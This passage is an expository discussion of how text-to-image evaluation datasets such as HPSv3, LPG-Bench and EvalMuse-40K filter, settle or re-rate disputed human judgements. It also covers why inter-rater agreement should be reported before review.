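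The defence is weaker for their other example, a bottle of Irn-Bru on a shelf. This prompt has a clear meaning, so a reference photo would solve the problem without removing the prompt.

Researchers can also have raters identify vague prompts directly. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) had raters mark whether each prompt was meaningful, because many prompts came from real users and some were unclear. Filtering prompts by such marks works best if raters judge the text before seeing any images, so that a model's failures cannot influence which prompts remain.

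### Keeping only clear preferences

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1.17 million side-by-side choices built to train an automatic measure of human preference. For most of the newly collected pairs, 9 to 19 raters chose the image they preferred, and the researchers set an agreement threshold of 90%. They then trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%.

This confidence differs from the share of raters who chose the winner. In the supplement, a pair with a vote of 8 to 1 (88.9%) has a confidence of 0.98. Another pair has a larger majority (94.7%) but a lower confidence of 0.95. Without a formula for confidence, other researchers cannot repeat the selection or tell how close a vote could be before the pair was dropped.

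Ma and colleagues report that raters agreed 76.5% of the time on average, compared with 59.9% for Human Preference Dataset v2, and take this as evidence of better annotation. But their dataset deliberately covers a wider range of quality, from the output of early image models to selected professional-looking photographs, which would raise agreement even if the annotation were no better.

The choice of raters may also have raised agreement. Applicants had to match the preferences of a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who agrees with the panel 80% of the time would have about a 63% chance of passing, while someone who agrees 70% of the time would have only a 24% chance. The test removes careless raters, but it also removes many attentive people whose taste differs from the panel's.

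Dropping close pairs is reasonable when training an automatic measure, because a label that marks one image as the winner carries little information if only 55% of people prefer it. But a test set that contains only clear wins doesn't test how the measure handles the close comparisons that separate the leading models.

### Settling split votes

The researchers behind *TIT-Score* kept their disputed pairs and had experts settle them. Their benchmark, LPG-Bench, has 200 long prompts and images from 13 models. Fifteen raters voted on each pair, choosing one image or a tie, and the researchers applied three rules in order:

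1. If at least 10 of the 15 raters gave the same answer, that answer stood.
2. Otherwise, an image won if at least 8 raters had chosen an image and at least 75% of those had chosen that one.
3. All other pairs went to three senior experts, whose majority decided. If all three gave different answers, the result was a tie.

The second rule can produce a winner that wasn't the most common answer. If 7 raters call a tie, 6 choose image A and 2 choose image B, then A wins with 75% of the 8 non-tie votes, although 9 of the 15 raters didn't choose it.

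The third rule replaces fifteen votes with three. This makes sense if the dispute came from a detail that most raters missed, because an expert may find it, but less sense if the two images are about equally good. If each expert were equally likely to choose A, B or a tie, they would still name a winner 52% of the time, and the final label would not show that the raters had been split.

The researchers then tested automatic measures only on the 12,832 pairs that had a winner. Thirteen models give 78 pairs per prompt, or 15,600 in all, so this left out about 18% of the pairs. The test therefore does not penalize a measure for giving very different scores to two images that people consider equal. Reporting each measure's accuracy separately for pairs settled by the first, second and third rules would show whether it fails mainly where people were also unsure.

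### Collecting more ratings for disputed images

Another option is to keep every image and collect more ratings where raters disagree. Han and colleagues did this for 40,000 images from 20 models. Three people first scored each image from 1 to 5 for alignment. If the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, more people rated the image. Each image's final label was the average of its three to six ratings.

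Suppose an image's first three ratings are 4, 4 and 1, and the 1 is a mistake. The average is 3. If three more raters each give a 4, the average rises to 3.5, because the mistake is now one of six ratings instead of one of three. If people really disagree about the image, the new ratings will probably differ too, and the average will be a better estimate of the general view.

This method avoids biasing the test towards easy images and uses the budget where single ratings are least reliable. It makes the average less dependent on any one rater, but it doesn't reduce disagreement between raters, as Han and colleagues put it. It also can't catch an error that all three of the first raters made.

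Researchers who use this method should calculate agreement from each image's first three ratings. Krippendorff's alpha gives more weight to images with more ratings, so calculating it from all the ratings would count the disputed images up to twice as heavily as the others.

### Reporting agreement before any review

Yu and colleagues show how to review disputed ratings without inflating the coefficient. Three people independently rated each image from 1 to 5 for image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. The researchers set the rules for review before the ratings began, calculated alpha from the initial ratings, and only then reviewed the cases where raters were at least two points apart.

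| Initial ratings | Share of cases | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 57.02% | Accepted |
| One point apart | 30.17% | Combined by a fixed rule |
| Two or more points apart | 12.81% | Reviewed |

Alpha was 0.717 for the initial ratings and would have been much higher if calculated after the review. If alpha used squared differences, the reviewed cases accounted for at least 56% of the observed disagreement. If the reviewers had settled on a single score for each of these cases, without changing the overall spread of scores, alpha would have risen to about 0.88 or more. A paper reporting only this figure could claim "almost perfect" agreement, even though the raters had not agreed that closely on their own.

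The report of the initial agreement could still be more complete. It gives a single alpha for three different questions, although people may agree more about image quality than about aesthetics. It also doesn't specify the distance function used to compute alpha. The table shows that pairs of raters chose the same score at most 71% of the time, so an alpha that gave no credit for near misses could not have exceeded 0.64. The reported alpha is higher, so it must include partial credit.

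The initial ratings also had shared influences. The raters had trained together and passed a qualification test, and they could see an AI judge's findings about the image while rating it. They couldn't see one another's scores, but the same findings could have moved all three in the same direction.

Publishing every individual rating gives readers more information than reporting the initial agreement. Wong and colleagues published all their judgements of facial expressions, and Rastogi and colleagues published all their safety ratings. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, apply a stricter or looser filter, and check whether the ranking of models changes when disputed images are put back.

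For readers to analyze the disagreement themselves, the files need an anonymous code for each rater, the original answers including ties and "unsure", and a mark on every rating that was later changed. Without rater codes, readers can't tell whether one harsh rater or many raters caused the disagreement. If the files contain only the corrected scores, readers can't recover the original agreement.
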